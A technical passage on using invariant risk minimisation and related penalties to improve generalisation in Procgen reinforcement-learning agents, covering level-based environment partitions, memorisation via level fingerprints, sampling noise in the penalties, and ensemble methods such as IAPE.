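A partition can also account for difficulty by giving each environment a similar mix of easy and hard levels. V-REx then doesn't penalise an agent merely because some levels are harder. But a spurious feature that is more reliable in easy levels than in hard ones will look equally reliable in every environment, so the penalty won't detect it.

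## Treating each level as its own environment

The simplest partition treats each training level as its own environment. The level's seed serves as the label, so nobody has to judge which levels are alike. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) train on the Procgen levels with seeds 1 to 200, and these seeds could serve as environment labels without extra labeling work.

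With unlimited data from each level, treating each level as its own environment is also the strictest way to divide up whole levels. A representation that satisfies IRM's constraint across single levels also satisfies it across groups of levels, because a group is a mixture of its members. In the invented game with the background $B$ and the sprite colour $K$, this partition exposes both features without anyone having to know about $u$ and $v$.

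All of this assumes that a level is the kind of thing that IRM calls an environment. It probably isn't.

### A level is closer to a single example

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a level, which they call an instance, as a deterministic function. Its input is a sequence of actions, and its output is the sequence of states, observations and rewards that those actions produce:

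$$\tau^i_t:\ \mathcal A^{t}\to\big(\mathcal S^{t+1},\,\mathcal O^{t+1},\,\mathcal R^{t}\big).$$

Here $i$ is the level and $t$ is the number of actions so far. $\mathcal A$, $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal O$ and $\mathcal R$ are the sets of actions, states, observations and rewards. The only randomness in the game is in drawing the function. Once it is drawn, the same actions in the same level always have the same result.

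The function is like a tree in which every branch is an action. The version of CoinRun that Bertran and colleagues use has 7 actions, and an episode lasts about 50 steps, so the tree of one level can contain $7^{50}$ paths, or roughly $10^{42}$. But all those paths come from one draw of the generator, so Bertran and colleagues treat the whole function as the equivalent of one sample in supervised learning. IRM needs many independent examples from each environment, and on this view an environment made from a single level supplies only one.

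Training on a finite set of levels also changes the agent's problem. In the full game, the current state is enough to predict the probabilities of what comes next. With a fixed set of levels, the episode's history provides extra information because it narrows down which level the agent is in, and the level determines what comes next. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based on the level's identity and the agent's place in it can achieve the best possible return on the training set. A policy based only on what the history reveals about the game's state may do worse on that set, although it can achieve the best possible return on the game as a whole.

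They illustrate this with a row of slot machines. The numbers here are invented. There are 15 machines, matching the number of actions in Procgen. One pays out 60% of the time and the others 30%, and each level fixes in advance what every machine will pay on every play. Always choosing the 60% machine wins 60% of plays in the long run. An agent that has memorised one level can find a machine that is about to pay on 99.7% of plays. If it picks at random among those machines and then repeats the same sequence of choices in a new level, it wins only about 34% of plays, because most of its choices were 30% machines that happened to pay in the first level.

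Bertran and colleagues distinguish two sources of information about a level's identity. One is its appearance, such as the background theme, and the other is its content, such as being the only training level with two enemies before the first platform. An agent could therefore still memorise the level from its content if the artwork were removed.

Their CoinRun experiment fits the theory. An agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. The first agent also reached the coin about 4.7 steps sooner on the training levels where it succeeded, though the difference varied widely between levels. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which a player who knows what lies ahead can take a running jump without checking the landing.

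They also derive a limit on the gap between training and test:

$$\mathbb E_I\big|V^I_\pi(\emptyset)-V_\pi(\emptyset)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\;\mathrm{MI}(I,\,\pi\circ b)}.$$

The left side is the expected difference between the policy's value on the set of training levels $I$ and its value on the whole game, both taken at the start of an episode ($\emptyset$ is the empty history). All values lie between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, and $|I|$ is the number of training levels. The function $b$ turns the agent's history into an internal representation. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, here the amount of information the learned policy contains about which levels were in the training set.

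If returns are shifted to run from $-5$ to $5$ and there are 200 levels, the right side is $\sqrt{\mathrm{MI}}$. A policy that carried 4 natural units of information (nats) about its training set would then have an expected gap of at most 2 points. With 800 levels and the same information, the limit would be 1 point. The formula does not include the number of steps played.

Trained agents do carry this kind of information. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) estimated how well the current level can be identified from an agent's features. This differs from the quantity in the bound but is easier to measure. Higher estimates were associated with larger generalisation gaps across the Procgen games and several ways of choosing training levels.

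*DRED* (2024) uses a linear classifier on the agent's penultimate layer and gives average estimates of 2.00 to 3.31 for five sampling methods. If the figures are in nats and the training set has the usual 200 levels, perfect identification would give $\ln 200\approx5.3$. The features thus contained much information about the level, though that alone doesn't prove the policy used it.

### The fingerprint argument

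A level fingerprint is any feature that identifies one training level. The argument that fingerprints defeat this partition is a derivation, and no Procgen experiment appears to test it directly. It has four premises:

1. Every training level has a fingerprint somewhere in what the agent observes, such as an exact background pattern or a unique arrangement of enemies.
2. If each level is an environment, each value of the fingerprint occurs in one environment only.
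3. IRM's constraint applies only where the environments overlap, or "in the intersection of the supports", as Arjovsky and colleagues put it.
4. The network is flexible enough to attach a separate answer to each fingerprint.

The first three premises imply that if a representation contains the fingerprint, the constraint has nothing to compare across environments. Level 17's fingerprint never appears in another environment, so no data from elsewhere can conflict with what the agent has learned about that level. With the fourth premise, a single predictor can be optimal in every environment by acting as a lookup table with one entry per level. A policy that memorises every level can therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly. This failure of support overlap arises from the way the partition is defined.

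The same result takes one line in the language of information. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) expresses the IRM principle through the mutual information between the target $Y$ and the environment $E$, given the features $\Phi$. An invariant representation should make this zero. But

$$I(Y;E\mid\Phi)\ \le\ H(E\mid\Phi),$$

where $H(E\mid\Phi)$ is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once the features are known. A fingerprint reduces that uncertainty to zero, so the left side is zero too, whatever the target is.

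The first premise is more likely to hold for an agent with memory than for one that sees single frames, because two levels can start with the same view. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent sees only the adjacent tiles. One training level contains a shortcut, and a new level starts with the same view. An agent that has learned to recognise the training level mistakes the new level for it and follows a route that doesn't work there.

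Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the number of levels. A network that can memorise 200 levels may not be able to memorise 100,000, and Cobbe and colleagues found that overfitting shrank as the number of training levels grew.

The argument shows that a memorising policy satisfies the constraint, but not that IRM would select it. IRM selects the representation with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraint. If the correct action can always be determined from the screen, a general policy can do as well as a memorised one, and the objective doesn't favour either. When something relevant is hidden, such as what lies beyond the edge of the screen, Bertran and colleagues' result applies and knowing the level can reduce the training loss.

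A fingerprint can also let a predictor use other spurious features without being penalised. In the invented game, a predictor that uses $B$ alone, with the same confidence everywhere, has an average loss of 0.500 and an IRMv1 penalty of $0.019\lambda$ per level. If the predictor also recognises the level and adjusts its confidence to match how reliable $B$ is there, 90% or 70%, the average loss falls to 0.468 and the penalty falls to zero, although the predictor still relies on the background. V-REx still penalises this predictor, because its losses of 0.325 and 0.611 are unequal, but it wouldn't penalise a policy that had memorised all the levels equally well.

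Grouping whole levels into environments does not close the loophole in IRM's constraint, because a fingerprint that occurs in only one level still occurs in only one environment. The same fingerprint can appear in two environments only if the partition splits the steps of a single level between them.

Levels do overlap in a more abstract sense. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) represents an observation as $s=\phi_m(u)$, where $u$ is the meaning of the situation, such as where the character stands relative to an obstacle, and $\phi_m$ is how it is drawn in level $m$. The same $u$ can occur in many levels. An encoder that recovered $u$ would create the overlap that IRM needs, but if the fingerprint already satisfies the constraint, the constraint does not push the encoder to recover $u$. One also cannot simply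 pair up matching situations because, as Xie and Zhang point out, the picture of $u$ in one level cannot be predicted from its picture in another.

### Forbidding features that reveal the level

An adversarial environment classifier doesn't have this problem. With one environment per level, the classifier can use a level's fingerprint to identify the environment, so the encoder has to remove it.

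The drawback is that useful features also reveal the level. For example, one level may have three pits and no enemies, while another has five enemies and no pits. A classifier given an accurate description of the agent's surroundings can tell the two levels apart, and the only way to prevent this completely is to blur the difference between a pit and an enemy. The true cause $X_1$ in the earlier example had the same problem. With large environments the conflict may be a matter of degree, but with single levels it almost always arises because they contain different obstacles in different proportions.

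Garcin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this drawback. They changed how often an agent trained on each level to directly minimise the information its features carried about the level. Of the methods they compared, this one gave the smallest generalisation gap, but the harm to training performance outweighed the benefit. Their more successful method favoured levels where the agent's value error was still high, which reduced the gap and slightly improved training performance. Neither method is a penalty on features, so the comparison shows only that less information about the level does not guarantee a better agent.

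A less drastic option is to compare only examples with the same target. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose this for image classifiers, after giving the supervised version of the fingerprint argument. They point out that a network can get around IRM by learning features that do not overlap between environments, and that the environment label itself is the extreme case. Their remedy adds a second penalty that pushes the features of each class $Y$ towards the same distribution in every environment:

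$$P(\Phi(X)\mid Y,E)\approx P(\Phi(X)\mid Y).$$

Features may then differ between environments because the classes occur in different proportions, but they may not otherwise reveal the environment.

Guo and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. One training environment had 90% of its examples in the first class and the other had 10%. The colours indicated both class and environment, and a parameter $\rho$ controlled how strongly. The table gives accuracy on a third environment in which colour was misleading.

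| Method | $\rho=0.8$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Class-wise adversarial matching | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with that matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Training on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Matching alone helped little, and IRM alone lost accuracy as the colours became more revealing. Combining the two came close to the greyscale classifier at $\rho=0.8$ but did no better than IRM alone at $\rho=0.9$. A simpler remedy, balancing the two classes within each environment, did not help IRM.

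In a game, the equivalent would be to compare only steps that require the same action. This still leaves a conflict if one level requires jumps over pits and another requires jumps over enemies. The parallel is also imperfect because in Guo and colleagues' work, the environment alone was a good predictor of the class. A level's number does little to help predict whether the agent should jump at the next step unless the agent also knows where it is in the level. The number is much more useful for predicting the value of a state.

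### Values differ where actions agree

Raileanu and Fergus illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal always lies to the right. The two opening screens show the same arrangement of agent, platform and bombs against different backgrounds, one black and one blue. Moving right is the best first action in both. A standard agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and it gets a reward of 10 at the end. With their discount factor of 0.999, the two opening values are

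$$10\times0.999^{24}\approx9.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad10\times0.999^{50}\approx9.51.$$

This difference comes from the part of the level that the agent can't see yet, not from anything on the opening screen. An agent can still predict the difference by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one means a long level. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the values would be 7.86 and 6.05, and the incentive to learn the backgrounds would be much greater.

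Suppose a penalty treats the two levels as environments, and the representation keeps only the arrangement of objects they share. If the target is the action, its average is the same in both environments and IRM's constraint holds. If the target is the value, the constraint fails because the same features go with 9.76 in one environment and 9.51 in the other. Adding the background colour to the representation satisfies the constraint, because the colour identifies the level. The penalty therefore favours a representation that identifies the level over one that would carry over to new levels.

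The effect can be large. The best shared prediction for the two opening screens is 9.64, which misses each value by about 0.125, so the squared errors add up to 0.03. The IRMv1 penalty on this prediction is about $11.7\lambda$, because the gradient multiplies the error by the size of the prediction. Agents usually train on rescaled rewards, which would change these figures. A predictor that uses the background has zero error and zero penalty.

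The V-REx penalty happens to be zero in this example because the shared prediction is equally wrong in both levels. Adding a third level of about 37 steps would make the penalty nonzero, because that level's value would be almost exactly 9.64 and the prediction's error there would be almost zero.

Garcin and colleagues express the general point as $V_i^\pi=V_C^\pi+v_i^\pi$, which splits the value of policy $\pi$ in level $i$ into a part common to the whole game and a part specific to that level. An agent can reach zero value loss only by learning the level-specific part. This also affects ordinary training, because many agents use one network for both the policy and the value estimate, so the features needed to reduce the value loss are also available to the policy.

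Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with each step, as if it depended on the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They also trained agents on six sets of levels, ranging in size from 200 to 10,000, and both the final value loss and the test score rose with the size of the set. We would expect this if agents predicted values accurately by memorising levels, but it is weak evidence that they do, because training on more levels would improve the test score anyway.

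### Hiding the order of observations

Raileanu and Fergus propose a remedy that doesn't use the seeds as labels. Their first step, DAAC, estimates the value with a separate network. The policy network learns to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is the extra return expected from taking a particular action rather than following the current policy. In the Ninja example, moving right should have a similar advantage in both levels, even though they differ in length.

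Their second step, IDAAC, adds an adversarial loss. A discriminator $D$ receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first one came earlier. The encoder of the policy network learns to keep it guessing:

$$L_E=-\tfrac12\log D(f_i,f_j)-\tfrac12\log\big(1-D(f_i,f_j)\big),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two sets of features. This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the discriminator gives even odds. If the discriminator is 90% sure of either order, the loss is 1.20.

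The reasoning is that features which reveal the order of observations also reveal something about how many steps remain, which is specific to the level. Roughly, the method compares earlier observations with later ones, and every level has both, so it avoids comparing the values of a short level with those of a long one.

This loss removes only some fingerprints. A plain blue background that stays the same throughout a level doesn't by itself show which of two frames came first, so the loss doesn't push the encoder to discard it. Raileanu and Fergus are concerned with backgrounds whose pattern changes as the agent moves through the level. The loss can also discourage useful features. In the grid where a robot must fetch a key before it can open a door, holding the key indicates that the episode is well under way, so the loss can discourage the encoder from representing it, even though the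 robot needs to know whether it has the key.

Most of the gain on Procgen came from the first step, DAAC. With PPO's score on the test levels set to 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7 over ten runs, with standard deviations of about 6. In Ninja, both scored 6.8, against 5.9 for PPO. Raileanu and Fergus tried six weights for the adversarial loss, from 0.001 to 0.2, and the smallest worked best overall. A variant of DAAC whose policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage did worse on the test levels, which supports their claim that the value target was a large part of the problem. They expect hiding the order to help most in games with a goal to reach, a limited view and levels of varying length.

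## Why a single level supplies too few independent samples

An invariance penalty uses estimates of the average loss in each environment, or of the slope of that loss, computed from the agent's most recent batch of experience. If every level is its own environment, a typical Procgen batch supplies about 82 steps per level, which may carry only as much information as two independent steps.

### What one training batch contains

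PPO alternates between playing and learning. In easy mode, Cobbe and colleagues run 64 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, for a batch of 16,384 steps. The agent goes through the batch three times, in eight parts each time, so it makes 24 updates before discarding the batch. With 200 training levels, a batch averages $16{,}384/200\approx82$ steps per level, and a single update uses only about 10 of them. Hard mode has four times as many copies and 500 levels, so a batch averages 131 steps per level.

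Each episode starts on a level picked at random from the training set, so some levels come up several times in a batch and many get no steps at all. If every episode lasts $L$ steps, the 64 copies run all or part of about $k=64\,(1+256/L)$ episodes, where the 1 accounts for the episode already under way in each copy when the batch begins. A given level is absent from all of them with probability $(1-1/200)^k$. The table gives this probability for episodes of 50 steps, roughly the length in Bertran and colleagues' CoinRun, and for an assumed length of 500.

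| | 50-step episodes | 500-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mode: episodes in the batch | 392 | 97 |
| Easy mode: absent levels, out of 200 | 28 | 123 |
| Hard mode: episodes in the batch | 1,567 | 387 |
| Hard mode: absent levels, out of 500 | 22 | 230 |

A level that doesn't appear in a batch contributes nothing to the penalty for that batch. When episodes are long, each level that does appear has more steps, about 213 in easy mode, but most of those steps come from one continuous stretch of play.

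### What 82 steps are worth

Consecutive frames of a game look almost the same, and the agent tends to be right or wrong about them together. Suppose the correlation between one step and the next is $r$, and that it shrinks by the same factor with every further step. The average over $n$ steps is then about as uncertain as an average over

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent steps. This is the effective sample size. With $r=0.95$, it takes 39 steps to match one independent step, so 82 steps are worth 2.1. (The formula is an approximation for long runs. The exact figure for 82 consecutive steps is 2.7.) The value 0.95 is only an illustration, and the true one will depend on the game and on the quantity in question. At $r=0.8$, the 82 steps would be worth about 9.

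Playing a level for longer helps only up to a point, because the level contains a limited number of distinct decisions. Cobbe and colleagues note that even in Chaser, where the enemies seem to move at random, their moves depend on the level's seed. Suppose a level has six places where the agent must choose between left and right, and some feature agrees with the correct choice 80% of the time across the whole game. In a single level, the feature will usually agree in four, five or six of the six places, so its agreement rate there typically differs from 80% by about 16 percentage points through chance alone. Another thousand episodes would give a more precise measurement of the rate in those six places but no new places to sample.

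### Noise that looks like a violation

IRMv1 squares the gradient in each environment. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g$ is an unbiased estimate of it from a sample, then

$$\mathbb E[\hat g^2]=g^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat g).$$

The variance is never negative, so sampling noise always raises the expected penalty. The optimiser treats this increase the same way as one caused by a real difference between environments.

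In the invented game, the predictor that uses the background $B$ alone has a true squared gradient of 0.019, both in levels where $B$ is right 90% of the time and in levels where it is right 70% of the time. One step contributes a gradient of $-0.2a$ or $+0.8a$, with $a=\ln4$, so its variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. This is 0.17 where $p=0.9$ and 0.40 where $p=0.7$, or 0.29 on average. With $n$ independent steps, the added noise averages about $0.29/n$ per environment, which equals the true squared gradient near $n=15$. At 2.1 effective steps, the noise is about 0.14, seven times the true squared gradient.

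Merging levels into larger environments reduces the noise quickly. The table uses the same batch of 16,384 steps with $r=0.95$ and assumes that each environment contains only levels where $B$ is equally reliable, so the signal stays at 0.019.

| Environments | Levels in each | Steps in each | Effective steps | Added noise | Noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 82 | 2.1 | 0.137 | 7.1 |
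| 20 | 10 | 819 | 21 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,638 | 42 | 0.007 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 100 | 8,192 | 210 | 0.0014 | 0.07 |

The noise does harm because it raises some predictors' penalties more than others. For example, a predictor that uses only the layout, is right in 95% of steps in every level, and is 95% confident in each prediction has a true penalty of zero. Noise adds $0.41/n$ to its estimated penalty, because each rare mistake incurs a large loss. With 2.1 effective steps, that estimate is about 0.20 per environment, against 0.16 for the background predictor. The layout predictor gets the higher estimated penalty whenever there are fewer than about six independent steps, and raising $\lambda$ then pushes the agent harder towards the background.

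More generally, a predictor that is right with probability $q$, and whose confidence is also $q$, picks up noise of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\Big)^2.$$

This is zero at $q=0.5$ and approaches zero again as $q$ approaches 1. An agent can therefore reduce the noise term either by never favouring one action over another or by never making a mistake on the training levels, which it can achieve by memorising them.

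V-REx has the same problem, because sampling noise also makes the losses unequal. The numbers in this example are nearly the same too, since the loss on a wrong step exceeds the loss on a right one by exactly $\ln4$.

Small samples can be a problem even in supervised learning, where environments contain far more examples. Arjovsky and colleagues found that their Colored MNIST model was not perfectly invariant for its most extreme outputs, and they suspect that too few examples produce such outputs to estimate the small differences between environments.

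### Multiplying two halves

Arjovsky and colleagues have a remedy for the noise. They draw two random mini-batches from the same environment, compute the gradient on each, and multiply the two gradients instead of squaring one. Their sample code does this within a single batch: it shuffles an environment's examples, separates the even positions from the odd ones, and multiplies the gradients of the two halves. If both halves have the same true gradient $g$, the expected product is

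$$\mathbb E[\hat g_1\hat g_2]=g^2+\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g_1,\hat g_2).$$

When the halves are independent, the covariance is zero and the product is correct on average.

Any one product is still a poor estimate. With one independent step in each half, the product for the background predictor has a standard deviation of about 0.33, seventeen times the signal, and is sometimes negative. Positive and negative errors cancel, though, so averaging over 200 levels reduces the standard error to 0.023, and more independent batches would reduce it further. Averaging doesn't remove the bias in squared gradients, because that bias is always positive.

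The sample code uses 10,000 independent random points per environment, so its two halves are independent. A single level doesn't supply independent samples like these. If 82 consecutive steps from one episode with $r=0.95$ are shuffled and split in two, each half contains near neighbours of the frames in the other, and the product keeps about 98% of the variance that the method was meant to remove.

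Comparing the first 41 steps with the last 41 does better, but it still keeps about 48%. It also introduces a problem because the start of a level differs from the end. If the agent is too cautious early on and too confident later, the two gradients have opposite signs. Their product is then negative and lowers the training loss, so training encourages both errors.

Running a second episode of the same level adds little information once the policy has settled. The agent's action draws in the two episodes are independent given the level, but the same actions always lead to the same result, so the second episode is nearly a copy of the first. The product then estimates the level's own squared gradient, which includes chance variation from its six decisions. In the example, this variation adds an average of 0.048 for the background predictor, two and a half times the signal, and 0.069 for the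 layout predictor, whose penalty should be zero.

The method works if an environment contains several levels and each level's data goes entirely into one half. With 100 levels, for example, 50 can be compared with the other 50. The generator drew the levels independently, so the incidental features of one half are unrelated to those of the other. Shuffling individual steps would remove this independence by putting data from the same level in both halves. An environment with one level can't be split this way, and an environment with two can be split only if both levels appear in the batch.

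The paper by Arjovsky and colleagues ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom wonders whether the episodes of a reinforcement-learning task could serve as environments. In Procgen an episode is one play of one level, so using each episode as an environment would divide the data even more finely than using each level.

### The data change with the policy

IRM assumes that each environment has a fixed distribution. But in reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour determines which parts of a level it sees, and this affects the penalty even with unlimited data. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

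Early in training, an agent that dies at the first pit in a level sees only the opening screens. Suppose the background agrees with the correct action 90% of the time in the first half of every level and 70% in the second half. If the agent is stuck in the first half of level 17 but finishes level 18, spending equal time in both halves, the rate of agreement is 90% in level 17 and 80% in level 18. The penalty detects the background because of the agent's uneven progress, although the two levels don't differ. Once the agent can finish both, both rates are 80% and the penalty no longer detects the background, even though it is just as spurious.

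A small sample is harder to enlarge because the policy changes during training. Data collected later from level 17 comes from a different policy, and possibly from a different part of the level.

### When the network fits its training data exactly

A network with zero training loss removes both the noise and the signal from the invariance penalty. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that any model with zero training loss in every environment is a solution of IRM, whichever features it uses. The loss can't go below zero, so no other predictor could do better in any environment. The paper proves the same for IRMv1 and a similar failure for V-REx, which compares losses that are then all equal.

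They also observed this in networks trained on Colored MNIST in the ordinary way, measuring the invariance penalty without applying it. The penalty rose at first, as the networks learned to use colour, and later fell towards zero as they memorised the images. At that point, 60% to 70% of test predictions still depended on the spurious feature. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with less training data.

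*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) tested the penalties with different amounts of data. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST when colour points to the wrong answer.

| Method | 25,000 images per environment | 12,500 images per environment |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.4% | 68.3% |

Halving the data also raised the accuracy of IRMv1 and V-REx on test images where colour was still helpful, which suggests that both methods were relying more on colour. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero at every sample size, so the problem would not have been visible in the training log. Bae and colleagues' own method, Meta-IRM, adjusts the network on one environment and then measures its loss on another, which makes memorising a single environment less useful. They point out that splitting a limited dataset into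 more environments leaves fewer examples in each, though their smaller environments still held thousands of separate images.

A better penalty may not solve this. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study linear classifiers with two training environments and far more input dimensions than examples. They show that in some settings, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with 99% probability, be wrong at least half the time when the spurious relation has its worst-case strength. Some classifiers in these settings fit the data and ignore the spurious feature, but no method can reliably find them from the data. A two-stage method that doesn't require fitting every example succeeds. The theorem concerns a worst-case shift, which Procgen's test levels don't have, so it is more a general warning about memorisation than a prediction of Procgen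 scores.

Procgen is in one respect easier to fit exactly than Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are random, because each Procgen level is deterministic. If the policy also always takes the same action in the same situation, the return from each step is a fixed number that a network can memorise. But PPO normally keeps some randomness in its actions, so the value loss won't reach exactly zero.

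A smaller network would memorise less, and Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that large networks are easier to train but harm IRM's ability to generalise. On Procgen, however, Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while a small network common in work on Atari games almost completely failed to train.

An invariance penalty may work better if it is increased partway through training. Experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* suggest increasing the IRM or V-REx penalty when the model begins to overfit, which on Colored MNIST was after about 100 passes through the data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) likewise imposes a large penalty only after 190 of 1,000 training steps. Finding the right moment requires data from the same environments that the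 model hasn't trained on. If each environment is a single level, there is no such data, because another episode is nearly a copy and another level is a different environment. If each environment is a group of levels, one can hold out a few levels from each group.

### Which remedies are worth their cost

Reducing the noise with larger batches takes far more steps than usual. With $r=0.95$, reaching 15 effective steps per level takes 585 actual steps, or a batch of 117,000 for 200 levels, about seven times the usual size. At that size, the noise still equals the signal. Reducing it to a tenth of the signal takes 1.17 million steps per batch, so the usual 25 million steps of training would provide only 21 batches. The actual reduction in noise would be smaller, because replaying a level doesn't keep producing new information.

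Batches of that size may also slow learning. Cobbe and colleagues tried other batch sizes for PPO and found no obvious gain. In supervised learning, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that batches of 1,000 images beat the full 50,000 on Colored MNIST for all seven invariance methods they tested, with average accuracy rising from 67.0% to 68.4%. They think the randomness of small batches helps training escape poor solutions. This doesn't make tiny samples safe, because a batch of 1,000 spread over two environments still has hundreds of independent images from each, whereas a level supplies the equivalent of only two independent steps.

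Storing old steps solves the problem of absent levels, because the penalty can draw on earlier plays. Rainbow, an agent that Cobbe and colleagues compared with PPO, already learns from stored steps, though its results on Procgen were less consistent than PPO's. Old steps remain valid for predicting the immediate reward, which in a deterministic level depends only on the state and the action. They are less suitable for predicting the return, because the agent might now play the rest of the level differently. Even a hundred stored plays of one level still contain the same six decisions.

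A running average of each level's gradient needs less memory. If each new batch counts for 10% and the old average for 90%, the result is about as steady as an average over 19 batches. In the example, this raises 2.1 effective steps to about 40 if the batches are independent. The information in the average is then typically nine batches, or 216 updates, out of date. To reduce $g^2$, the optimiser follows $2g\,\nabla g$, where $\nabla g$ is the derivative of $g$ with respect to the network's weights. The running average also lets the optimiser take $g$ from the old average and $\nabla g$ from the new batch, so most of the sampling noise in the two is unrelated. This is similar to multiplying two halves, and it has the same weakness when both come from one level.

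Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty by squaring each example's gradient before averaging, so its expected value no longer depends on the sample size. In the invented game, this average is 0.31 for the background predictor and 0.41 for the better layout predictor, so minimising it alone would favour the background predictor. One version of their method also penalises the variance of this average between environments, which is 0.013 for the background predictor when the environments separate reliable levels from unreliable ones, and zero for the layout predictor. They report better results than earlier IRM methods on image datasets, but estimating that variance again requires enough independent data from each environment.

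Using fewer, larger environments is the only one of these remedies that adds new decisions to each environment. Ten environments of twenty levels would cut the noise to about a third of the signal without changing the batch, and would allow the two-halves method to split by level. Levels where the background is reliable must still be grouped separately from levels where it isn't, or the signal shrinks along with the noise. Merging too far also leaves too few environments to rule out every spurious dimension. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, ten environments can rule out at most nine, whereas 200 single levels could in principle rule out 199 if each supplied unlimited data.

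## Random groups of levels

The next partition splits the training levels at random into a few groups, each large enough to be representative of the whole game. The generator draws levels independently, so any rule that ignores their content works as well as random assignment. For example, seeds 1 to 20 could form one group and seeds 21 to 40 another.

A group of twenty levels has about twenty times the effective sample size of a single level, but the groups differ only by chance because all the levels are samples from the same distribution. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) notes that dividing such samples into environments is useful only if the resulting environments are heterogeneous.

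### The signal shrinks with the noise

In the invented game, the background $B$ is right 90% of the time in half of the levels and 70% in the other half. A random group of $n$ levels mixes the two kinds, so its rate typically differs from 80% by $10/\sqrt n$ percentage points. For the predictor that uses $B$ alone, the true squared gradient in IRMv1 therefore averages $0.019/n$. The noise from having few steps also falls as $1/n$. The table uses the earlier batch of 16,384 steps and treats each group as a fresh draw from the whole game. All of these numbers are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

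| Groups | Levels in each | Signal, random groups | Signal, groups sorted by $u$ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.137 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0010 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.019 | 0.0014 |

With random groups, the noise is about seven times the signal at any group size, so raising $\lambda$ to restore the signal also restores the noise.

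Multiplying the gradients of two halves of a random group doesn't make the penalty work either. If the halves contain different levels, the expected product is the square of the gradient over the whole game, which is zero for this predictor. Differences between levels are part of the sampling noise in a random group, so the method removes them too.

Random groups therefore add little to an ordinary invariance penalty. They are more useful to a method that trains a separate policy on each group and then looks at how those policies behave on levels from other groups.

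### The instance-agnostic policy ensemble

Bertran and colleagues propose a method of this kind, the instance-agnostic policy ensemble (IAPE). It has one large network that all the groups share and a small set of weights for each group:

1. The shared network turns the history of observations, actions and rewards into a representation $b$. It consists of an image network followed by a recurrent layer of 256 units, which carries information from one step to the next.
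2. Each group $m$ has its own policy $\pi_m$ and its own value estimate. Each of these "heads" is a single layer on top of $b$, so in CoinRun a group adds only about 2,000 weights.
3. The average of the $M$ policies is the consensus policy, $\bar\pi(a\mid b)=\frac1M\sum_m\pi_m(a\mid b)$. It plays all the training levels, and later the new ones.
4. Data from a level update the shared network and the heads of that level's group. The other groups' heads don't learn from that level.

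Bertran and colleagues assume that each group contains a representative sample of what can happen in the game, so that each could in principle support a general policy. Their appendix says they used ten groups. With 500 training levels, an even split would put 50 in each. They don't explain how they assigned levels to groups, so treating the groups as random is an inference from the assumption that each group is representative.

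Since the consensus policy collects the data, each head has to learn from actions that it might not have chosen. The standard correction is an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the head's own policy divided by their probability under the consensus policy. When estimating the value of step $\tau$, the method multiplies the reward that follows step $t$ by

$$w_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\prod_{j=\tau}^{t}\frac{\pi_m(a_j\mid b_j)}{\bar\pi(a_j\mid b_j)},\ \tfrac12,\ 2\right),$$

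where $a_j$ is the action taken at step $j$ and $b_j$ is the representation at that step. Clipping keeps the weight between one half and 2. Without it, a few unlikely sequences of actions could dominate the estimate.

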